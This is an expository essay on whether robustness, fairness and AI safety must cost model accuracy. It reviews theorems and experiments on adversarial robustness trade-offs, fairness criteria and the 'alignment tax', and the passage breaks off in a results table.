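# Does safety have to cost capability? Lessons from the robustness–accuracy and fairness–accuracy debates in machine learning

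## What it means to say that a desired property costs accuracy

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or a loan applicant "will repay" or "will default". Developers train it on examples with known labels and test it on examples they held back. They usually measure its standard accuracy (also called clean accuracy), which is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly.

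Developers often want models to have properties besides accuracy. A bank may want its loan model to treat two groups alike, and a carmaker may want its sign reader to withstand tampering. From the late 2010s, many machine-learning researchers argued that such properties must cost accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the conflict was inherent in one artificial task. How far such claims hold depends on what "cost" means.

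### Robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model misclassify it. For images, the attacker is usually allowed to change the brightness of each pixel by at most a fixed amount, called the perturbation size and written ε. A common choice is 8/255, which means each pixel can change by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a difference people hardly notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change to each. If a model labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly and an attacker can make it mislabel 40 of those 90, its standard accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%.

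Testers can't try every allowed change to an input, so they run attack programs instead. The accuracy they report is therefore an upper bound, which a stronger attack may lower. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, is the standard test.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered, at each step, to fool the current model. Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ that make the average loss L (a measure of error) small on the training examples. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst allowed version of each example:

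$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here x is the image, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change. For a photograph of a cat, the program first searches for the small change that most lowers the current model's confidence in "cat", then adjusts the model to label the changed photograph "cat". The search slows training because it must be repeated for every adjustment.

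### Three fairness requirements

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome being predicted, here 60% for A and 40% for B.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. If the bank approves 50 applicants from A, it must approve 50 from B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, the bank could comply while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Second, when base rates differ, the rule forbids a perfect predictor. In the example, a perfect predictor would approve 60 and 40. Approving equal numbers from each group produces at least 20 wrong decisions among the 200, so no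 model that satisfies parity can be more than 90% accurate here.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which requires every group to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. If the bank approves 80% of the people in A who would repay and 10% of those who would not, it must do the same in B. A perfect predictor meets this requirement because its rates are 100% and 0% in both groups. The requirement can still reduce an imperfect predictor's accuracy. If the bank's records predict repayment better in A than in B, the bank has to make less accurate decisions in A than it otherwise could.

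Calibration concerns scores rather than decisions. Among applicants to whom the model gives a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% should repay, in both group A and group B. Fairness requirements can also conflict with one another, regardless of how each affects accuracy.

### The measured frontier and the attainable one

Take four invented image classifiers.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
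|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 88% | 40% |
| 4 | 84% | 55% |

Nobody has a reason to use model 3, because model 2 has higher standard and robust accuracy. Models 1, 2 and 4 form the measured frontier, the best combinations of the two goals that existing methods have reached. Along this frontier, the first 45 points of robust accuracy come with a loss of 5 points of standard accuracy, and the next 10 with a loss of another 6. These losses can shrink as methods improve, even with the same photographs and attacker. If someone published a fifth model with 91% standard and 58% robust accuracy, models 2 and 4 would drop off the frontier, and a gain of 58 points in robust accuracy would come with a loss of only 4 points of standard accuracy.

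For a given task and set of definitions, the attainable frontier consists of the best combinations of accuracy and the desired property that any method could reach with unlimited data and computing power. The accuracy loss that remains on this frontier is the intrinsic cost. Method cost is the part of an observed loss that better data, training, models or measurement could remove. When accuracy is the only requirement, the best model is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest error possible when the true data distribution is known. Even that classifier usually makes mistakes, because two applicants with identical records may behave differently.

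Every model that anyone trains gives a lower bound on the attainable frontier: at least this much is possible. To find out how much room is left one needs an upper bound as well, and upper bounds are much harder to get. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, worked one out for fairness. They defined the frontier as the highest accuracy that any classifier h can reach while the gap between groups stays below a chosen tolerance α:

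$$\max_h \Pr(\hat{Y}=Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{fairness gap} \le \alpha$$

where Y is the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction. Searching through all classifiers is hopeless, so they searched through tables of rates instead: how often people of each group and each true outcome receive each prediction. Most such tables are impossible, because a classifier works only from a person's recorded features and cannot separate people whose records look the same. A result that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s makes it possible to tell which tables some classifier could produce. The algorithm finds the most accurate table that meets the fairness requirement and checks it against Blackwell's conditions. If the table fails, the algorithm adds the condition it violates most and tries again. Without this check the bound sat close to 100% accuracy and was useless.

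Wang and colleagues then compared the bound with existing methods for equalized odds on two common data sets, Adult (census records, for predicting income) and COMPAS (records of criminal defendants, for predicting reoffending). The best methods came very close to the bound, so almost all the accuracy they lost on these data sets was intrinsic, and new methods would recover little of it. The researchers treated each data set as the whole population, training and testing on the same records. Their results therefore show what the methods can do with ample data, not how well they work on new people when data are scarce.

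A further experiment in the same study shows that an intrinsic loss of accuracy depends on the information available for the task. The experiment erased entries at random from the records, always 10% for one group but 10%, 50% or 70% for the other, and filled each gap with the most common value. As the second group's records got worse, the upper bound fell. No algorithm will remove an intrinsic loss, but a bank may reduce it by collecting better records, which changes the task.

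### Five sources of an observed loss

When a robust or fair model scores lower than an ordinary one, the loss can come from the task and the definitions, from too little data, from weak training methods or too little computing power, from a model class that is too limited, or from faulty measurement. Only a loss from the task and the definitions is intrinsic. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) similarly sorted the explanations for the accuracy loss in robust models, but left out measurement.

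The bank under demographic parity loses accuracy because of the task and the definitions. More data would not reduce this loss, but a different definition of fairness would. Nakkiran rejected this kind of explanation for photographs because people seem to classify images robustly, so a robust classifier must exist. This argument shows only that human accuracy is compatible with robustness, and on some benchmarks people are less accurate than machines.

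Too little training data can cause a loss of accuracy, because a robust model has to classify both a photograph and every small variation of it correctly, and may need more examples to learn that. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The gap in standard accuracy narrowed as the training set grew, which an intrinsic tradeoff alone would not explain.

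Even when a good model exists and there is enough data to learn it, the training procedure may fail to find it. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, whose work Nakkiran reviews, constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists but any procedure would need an impractical amount of computation to learn one, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

A trade-off can arise only because the class of models is too limited. Nakkiran gives an example in which each input is a long list of numbers, all +1 or −1, and each number matches the correct label (also +1 or −1) with probability 0.51. The sign of the sum predicts the label very accurately, because with 100,000 numbers the sum lies about 2,000 on the correct side of zero and chance variation is only around 300. But an attacker who may shift every number by one half can move the sum by 50,000. No linear classifier, meaning one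 that takes a weighted sum and checks its sign, withstands this attack. Among linear classifiers that add up some subset of the numbers, Nakkiran proved a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds every number back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and loses no accuracy.

Method cost can be hard, or even impossible, to remove in practice. In another of Nakkiran's constructions, one number in the input reveals the answer, but it is so small that an attacker can erase it. The rest of the input also determines the answer, but computing the answer from it takes exponentially long. A perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists, so by the definition above there is no intrinsic cost, but no computer could run that classifier on large inputs.

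Measurements of how much accuracy is lost can mislead in several ways. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and wrong labels in the test set can make a model lose points for correct answers. The most common problem is the choice of baseline, the model used for comparison. Suppose a robust model has a standard accuracy of 85%. The same network, trained on the same photographs without the adversarial step, reaches 87%, so robustness seems to lower accuracy by 2 points. The best published ordinary model reaches 95%, but it is larger and was trained on extra photographs. With that model as the baseline, robustness seems to lower accuracy by 10 points.

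The 2-point figure isolates the effect of adversarial training. The 10-point figure also includes the effects of model size and training data, though it may be the one that matters to a company choosing between those two existing models. An unequal comparison can also understate the accuracy loss. If the robust model was trained on extra photographs that the 87% model lacked, training both on the same data might raise the ordinary model's accuracy to 90% and the loss to 5 points.

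### The alignment tax

The same question arises in AI safety. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and to act as people intend, and this training may make the models worse at mathematics, programming or ordinary conversation. If it does, a company that skimps on safety gains an advantage over one that does not. It then matters whether research can eliminate the loss or whether the loss is intrinsic, in which case someone has to bear it or regulators have to impose it on everyone. This loss is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax, and it includes any capability, money or time lost by making an AI system safe or aligned.

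The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *aligning adds time* in 2017 that a careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that took every shortcut. The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* later distinguished between lost performance, the expense of development, and delay before release. Leike also suggested measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%.

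Recent papers mostly use "tax" to mean lost performance, but they measure the loss from different baselines. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the safety-trained model's score on general tests from the model's score after pretraining and before any further training. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) measures the drop from a reasoning model just before its safety training. If a hypothetical model scores 60 after pretraining, 75 after learning to reason step by step, and 72 after safety training, the tax is 3 points by the *SAVeR$^2$* definition and minus 12, a gain, by the other.

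Some definitions also assume that the loss is unavoidable, which ought to be an open question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the safety tax to the accuracy that image classifiers lost in adversarial training, and defines it as safety training that "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". The survey's evidence, that existing methods reduce the loss without quite eliminating it, describes only the measured frontier. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, more cautiously concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that the loss is unavoidable.

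## The 2018 theorem that robust classifiers must be less accurate

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training and may need more data. Tsipras and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough of both would still lose standard accuracy, and found in their experiments that this did happen. An ordinary network reached a standard accuracy of 92.2% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks trained against attacks of size 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 reached 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 0% for the ordinary network to 41.9% for the network trained at that size. Training instead on an even mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs altered at 8/255 raised standard accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

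The loss was surprising because many researchers thought of adversarial training as a kind of data augmentation. Developers often add shifted or mirrored copies of photographs to the training set, which teaches a network to ignore such changes and usually makes it more accurate. Adversarial training similarly adds altered copies, but chooses the ones that most confuse the network. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised standard accuracy when they trained on only a few examples, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but lowered it when they used the full training sets. They therefore looked for a cause that would remain even with unlimited data, and built an artificial task in which they could prove that one exists.

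### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features. The feature x₁ equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn independently from a normal distribution whose mean leans very slightly towards the label:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

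Suppose that p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, and the mean stays 0.03 on the correct side of zero. The average has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.13% of the time. A classifier that ignores the strong feature and predicts the sign of this average therefore has a standard accuracy of about 99.9%.

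Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time, so robust accuracy is below 1%. This change is much smaller than each weak feature's natural variation of about 1. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right 95% of the time.

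Robust accuracy depends heavily on the size of the attack. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.01, the mean of the weak features would still be 0.02, and the averaging classifier would keep a robust accuracy of about 98%.

### The theorem and its proof

One might hope that a cleverer combination of the features would be both 99% accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none exists. For any classifier whatever, and any attack size ε of at least 2η,

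$$\text{standard accuracy}\ \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy}\ \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof relies on the fact that when the attacker subtracts 2η from the weak features of an input from class +1, those features follow exactly the distribution of class −1. A classifier therefore cannot use them to distinguish an attacked +1 from an ordinary −1. It could only use the strong feature, which is sometimes wrong even on ordinary inputs.

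The strong feature and the weak features indicate the same label in a share p of ordinary inputs. Let A be the classifier's error rate on these inputs. In the remaining share, 1 − p, the strong feature is wrong and conflicts with the weak features. Let B be the error rate on those inputs. The standard error is then pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ.

The attack reverses the weak features. Inputs on which the features agreed now show a conflict, and the strong feature is the one that is right. To the classifier they look the same as ordinary inputs with a conflict, where it goes with the strong feature in a share B of cases. It therefore labels a share B of them correctly. In the other attacked inputs, all the evidence indicates the wrong label, and the classifier is right only in a share A of cases. Its accuracy under this attack is

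$$pB+(1-p)A\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\big(pA+(1-p)B\big)\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where the first inequality holds because p is at least one half.

With p = 0.95, the features conflict in 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes errors on 1% of all inputs, so it can go with the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts. Under attack, the features conflict in 95% of inputs, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. At 96% standard accuracy, the limit is 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit is 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves. Each percentage point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

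The theorem covers every classifier, so more data, more computing power or a larger network cannot remove the loss in this task. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier is not robust. But the loss exists only because the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If p were 1, a classifier could use that feature alone and be right every time, with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that ordinary training can miss a reasonable robust classifier when one exists. Their proof covers a soft-margin support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, on data with slightly more informative weak features (η at least 0.04 when d is 10,000) and p at most 0.975. Ordinary training produced more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gave the weak features no weight and reached an accuracy of p on both measures.

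### What the theorem might mean for photographs

Tsipras and colleagues were cautious about real data, describing the accuracy loss in practice as "possibly a manifestation of an inherent tension" between accuracy and robustness that "may in fact be an inevitable consequence" of pursuing both. To the objection that people recognise objects both accurately and robustly, they replied that machines outscore people on some benchmarks, potentially because machines use fragile features that people do not respond to. They added that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's best networks may still depend on fragile features and lose accuracy without them. That may be true, but such a loss would be due to the method, since a better one could find the perfect classifier.

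They also looked for the same pattern in real images, using linear classifiers that told handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. When they trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the most informative pixels, it was robust. As they added less informative pixels, its standard accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

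Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, carried the idea over to deep networks. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robust if it stays correlated after the worst allowed change:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb E[y f(x)]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

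In the worked example above, the strong feature's correlation with the label is 0.90. The attack reduces this to 0.84, so the feature is robust. A weak feature's correlation is 0.03, which becomes −0.03 under attack, so the feature is useful but non-robust.

To test whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong. They changed each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might look unchanged to a person but be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs with correct labels. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%. The new network could have learned this only from the small changes, apart from a little information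 about visible features that may have leaked into the labels.

A harder version of the experiment largely rules out leakage as the explanation. Ilyas and colleagues chose each new label by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat, so that a network relying on visible features would learn to give wrong answers. The new network still classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly. On a version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, with its classes merged into a few broad groups, accuracy was 87.9% in the original experiment and 64.4% in the harder one.

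These results show that ordinary networks can use patterns that people do not see and attackers can reverse, but not that a network needs such patterns to be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues pointed this out themselves, describing a task with the same kind of non-robust features in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Non-robust features force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy only if the robust features do not contain enough information to classify accurately.

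Later work questioned how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which these features are as useful as natural ones only if a network can learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that such bugs can exist. A developer can remove a blind spot without losing useful information, so doing so need not lower the network's accuracy.

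### The reply from separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image classification lacks the structure the theorem needs. They called a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For the usual attack on images, distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value. If the data are r-separated, an attacker who can move each picture by less than r cannot turn pictures from two different classes into the same picture.

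They measured the distance between the closest two images with different labels in each of four image collections. Brightness here runs from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is about 0.031. Restricted ImageNet is the version with merged classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Closest pair between test and training sets | Closest pair within the training set | Usual attack size ε |
|---|---|---|---|
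| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures, such as three of the 73,257 training examples in SVHN. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training photographs with different labels differ by 54 brightness steps in at least one pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel in both photographs by at most 8 steps cannot make them identical.

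Yang and colleagues then proved that every r-separated distribution has a classifier with 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against attacks up to size r. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After an attack of size r, it is at most r from its own class and at least r from every other, so no other class is closer. In CIFAR-10, if 0.212 were the true minimum distance between classes, a photograph altered by 0.031 would be at least 0.181 from every picture of another class.

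They also noted that the artificial task in the 2018 theorem is not r-separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions extend without limit, so inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close. The theorem also requires an attack at least as large as the gap between the class means, whereas attacks on images are much smaller than the class separation they measured. They concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" for neural networks and image classification.

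The measurement covers only the images in the collections, so it cannot support such a firm conclusion. The artificial task shows how misleading a finite sample can be. Suppose someone draws 50,000 examples from it, each with 10,000 weak features. The class means differ by only 0.06 in each weak feature, but two individual examples differ by far more through chance, and with so many features, at least one will differ by several units. By a rough calculation, even the closest pair from opposite classes would be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the attack size of 0.06. The ratio for CIFAR-10 is about 7, so the artificial task looks far better separated, yet every classifier for it faces the trade-off.

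The same calculation shows a problem with the comparison of attack sizes. The theorem's condition is about the distance between class means in a single weak feature, which is 0.06 in the example. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between individual images, which corresponds to the value of more than 4. One distance can be large when the other is small.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not prove that a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on the underlying distribution. They argued that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, and that such a classifier is possible if the collections represent all the images that could occur. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) instead allows for classes that overlap, so that even the best classifier makes some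 errors, and derives from the overlap an upper limit on provable robust accuracy. Distances within finite collections of pictures cannot settle the empirical question of which assumption fits photographs better. The measurements do show that the benchmarks do not contain many test pictures that an attacker could turn into training pictures of another class.

### Whether training can find the robust classifier

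Even if the classes are separated, nobody can use the classifier in the proof, because it requires a list of every possible picture in each class. Yang and colleagues built example networks to show that neural networks can represent accurate and robust classifiers for some of these collections, but they left open how to train such networks in practice.

*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives a reason training may be difficult. If a straight line separates two classes with space on both sides, many slightly different lines are perfectly accurate. When the attack is as large as the separation allows, only one line is also perfectly robust. To find it, a learner must see examples near the edges of both classes, and how many it needs depends on the number of features in each input.

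The networks that Yang and colleagues trained had this problem. One network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, classified 99.8% of the training photographs correctly but only 83.5% of the test photographs. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. The network could evidently represent a classifier that was robust on the training photographs, but what it had learned did not carry over to new ones.

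They tried to narrow this gap by combining dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on memorised details, with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network when a small change to the input alters its output. With the heaviest penalty they tried, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and standard accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. Because dropout improved both measures, part of the observed loss came from the training method. An ordinary network still reached 93.8% standard accuracy, 9 points higher.

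### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran suggested that the same losses may come from model classes that are too limited. In his example with many numbers equal to +1 or −1, the trade-off among linear classifiers that add up some subset of the numbers takes the form

$$\text{adversarial error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma}\ \ge\ 1$$

for some constant γ, where adversarial error is the share of inputs misclassified under attack. As the standard error approaches zero, the adversarial error must approach 100%. A classifier that adds up more numbers averages out more chance variation, but it also gives the attacker more numbers to shift. The same classifiers withstand random noise of the size that the attacker may use, because random shifts mostly cancel out.

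Nakkiran's example closely resembles the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where a classifier also gains accuracy by adding up many weak signals. In Nakkiran's example, the attacker can turn a 1 into 0.5, a value that never occurs in an ordinary input, so rounding undoes the change. But in the 2018 task, the attacked weak features have exactly the distribution of ordinary features from the other class, so no processing can reveal the change. A trade-off is intrinsic when small changes can turn inputs from one class into inputs that would also be natural in another. If the changes leave a recognisable trace, a richer model may be able to remove them.

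Some evidence suggests that model size matters for real images. Nakkiran cited experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues in which larger networks were more robust, up to a point. The MNIST results of Yang and colleagues fit this pattern. In a small network, TRADES with the heaviest penalty lowered standard accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%. In a larger network, standard accuracy was 99.5% with ordinary training and 99.6% with TRADES, and robust accuracy was 98.7%. The larger network removed the whole loss on this easy task, but that does not show it would do the same with photographs, where the remaining gap was much larger.

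### The 2026 result on decision boundaries

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class tasks with no limits on the model class. They compared the classifier that adversarial training would ideally produce with the Bayes-optimal one. Each classifier divides the input space into two regions, separated by a decision boundary. They measured the greatest distance by which the two classifiers' regions differ within any bounded part of the space.

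They proved that this distance is at most a constant times ε when the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε when it may have corners. Halving the attack size therefore halves the limit for a smooth boundary and reduces it by about 30% for one with corners. They gave examples indicating that these rates are the best possible. The proof assumes that the probability densities of the two classes vary continuously and that the gap between them grows steadily with distance from the boundary.

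The result supports Nakkiran's view that flexible classifiers can do better than simple ones, but it does not contradict the 2018 theorem. Morris and colleagues describe that theorem as a result about linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers. They also measure how far the boundary moves, and a small movement can change many predictions. In the worked example, a typical input lies only 0.03 from the averaging classifier's boundary, so moving the boundary by 0.06, the size of the attack, could reverse almost every prediction. A bound on standard accuracy would also have to account for how many inputs lie near the boundary, and nearly all of them may lie near it when each input has thousands of features.

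Their theorem for finite data is even further from practice, because it requires a number of examples that grows like (1/ε) raised to a power between 1.5 and 3 times the number of features. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. At ε = 0.031, and ignoring constants, the required number of examples has at least about 7,000 digits. The theorem therefore applies to photographs only in an ideal case where data is practically unlimited.

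Researchers also continue to prove trade-offs in artificial tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, on data drawn from overlapping normal distributions. In all but the simplest version of the task, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. Ilyas and colleagues had described a similar mechanism for two normal distributions. The most accurate classifier relies most on the directions in which the data vary least, and small attacks often do the most damage in those directions. Robust training makes the classifier less sensitive to them, even though they help it classify ordinary inputs.

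The 2018 result remains part of the standard account of deep learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of the field, presents it with the same example of one robust feature and many fragile ones. Zhao's version begins "There are distributions where", so it claims the tradeoff only for some distributions, which is all that Tsipras and colleagues proved. For real photographs, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that robust classifiers are still on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the benchmark. That gap was measured on existing models, and we can't use the theorem to determine how much of it is intrinsic, because nobody knows whether photographs resemble the artificial task.

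## Accuracy lost because robust training had too few examples

An accurate and robust classifier for photographs might exist even though nobody has enough training images to find it. Every current method for making a model robust would then reduce its accuracy. But none of this loss would be intrinsic, because the attainable frontier is defined for unlimited data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task of this kind.

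### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

The task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d features, and each feature is a mean value for the class plus random noise:

$$x_i = y\,\theta_i + \sigma z_i,\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The learner does not know the means θ and must estimate them from labelled examples.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, every θᵢ is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and an attacker can change each feature by 0.5. Someone who knew the means would add up the features and check the sign of the sum. For an input from class +1, the sum is 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 500. The attacker can lower it by at most 5,000, which leaves the average ten standard deviations above zero, so this classifier is almost never wrong, with or without an attack.

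A learner with a single example from class +1 can use the example's features as weights. It multiplies each feature of a new input by the matching feature of the example and adds up the results. For another input from class +1, this weighted sum is again 10,000 on average, now with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so standard accuracy is above 99.9%. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is about 4 instead of 1. An attacker who shifts every feature in the most harmful direction can lower the sum by about 20,000, which reduces robust accuracy almost to zero. Averaging five examples cancels enough of the noise to raise robust accuracy to a little over 50%, and averaging ten raises it above 99%.

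The gap widens as the number of features grows. Schmidt and colleagues set the noise so that one example is always enough for 99% standard accuracy. They proved that the number of examples n needed for robust accuracy then lies between two limits:

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where c and c′ are constants. With a hundred times as many features, robust learning needs roughly ten times as many examples. The upper limit comes from the averaging method. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, however much computing power it has. Below it, the expected robust accuracy is hardly better than guessing.

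To prove the lower limit, Schmidt and colleagues assumed that the true means are random, so that no algorithm can have them built in. The learner estimates the means from n examples. Given these examples, new inputs from class +1 are centred on the estimate and new inputs from class −1 on its negative. If every number in the estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Both classes are then centred on zero, given the same examples, and the learner can only guess. Someone who knew the true means could still tell the classes apart, whereas in the artificial task of the 2018 theorem nobody could do so after the attack.

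Schmidt and colleagues found signs of a similar shortage in real images. Like the networks that Yang and colleagues later trained, a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 was robust on its training photographs but much less so on new ones, where its standard accuracy was about 87% and its robust accuracy 47%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving much earlier than robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

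The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the task and the model. When every feature is +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's example, linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 can learn to be robust from one example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed layer that separates dark from light pixels greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

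### The "No Free Robustness" theorem

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs tasks in which the shortage is far worse. Its theorem holds for a training set of any size. For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, each input has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives 4,194,304 possible combinations. A hidden rule assigns a label to each combination. The last feature has the same sign as the label but is tiny, for example +0.01 or −0.01.

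A perfectly accurate classifier is easy to learn, since the sign of the last feature always gives the label. A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It looks up the first 22 features in the hidden rule, and an attacker would have to change one of them by at least 1 to mislead it. But a learner has to discover that rule from examples, and 50,000 of them cover at most 1.2% of the combinations. On the other combinations, the attacker sets the last feature to zero, which leaves no clue to the label. Averaged over all possible rules, any learner is then right half the time. Even if it is always right on the combinations it has seen, its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%.

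Adversarial training encourages a model to ignore the fragile last feature. A model that did so here would be right only about half the time, even on ordinary inputs. Its developers would lose nearly 50 points of standard accuracy with every robust training method they tried. None of that loss would be intrinsic, because a learner with about 20 million examples would have seen 99% of the combinations and could remember their labels. Each additional feature doubles the number of examples the learner needs.

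The theorem averages over all possible rules, nearly all of which assign labels without any pattern. Photographs do have patterns, since what a model learns from some cats helps it recognise others. Prach and Lampert therefore checked whether CIFAR-10 also has strong features that are hard to learn from and weak features that are easy to learn from. They split the photographs into 3,072 principal components, which are patterns of pixels ordered by how much the photographs vary along them, and trained ordinary and robust networks on selected components. The robust accuracy they report is a guaranteed minimum for changes with a total (Euclidean) size of up to 36/255.

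| Components kept | Share of variation | Standard accuracy of ordinary network | Robust accuracy of robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
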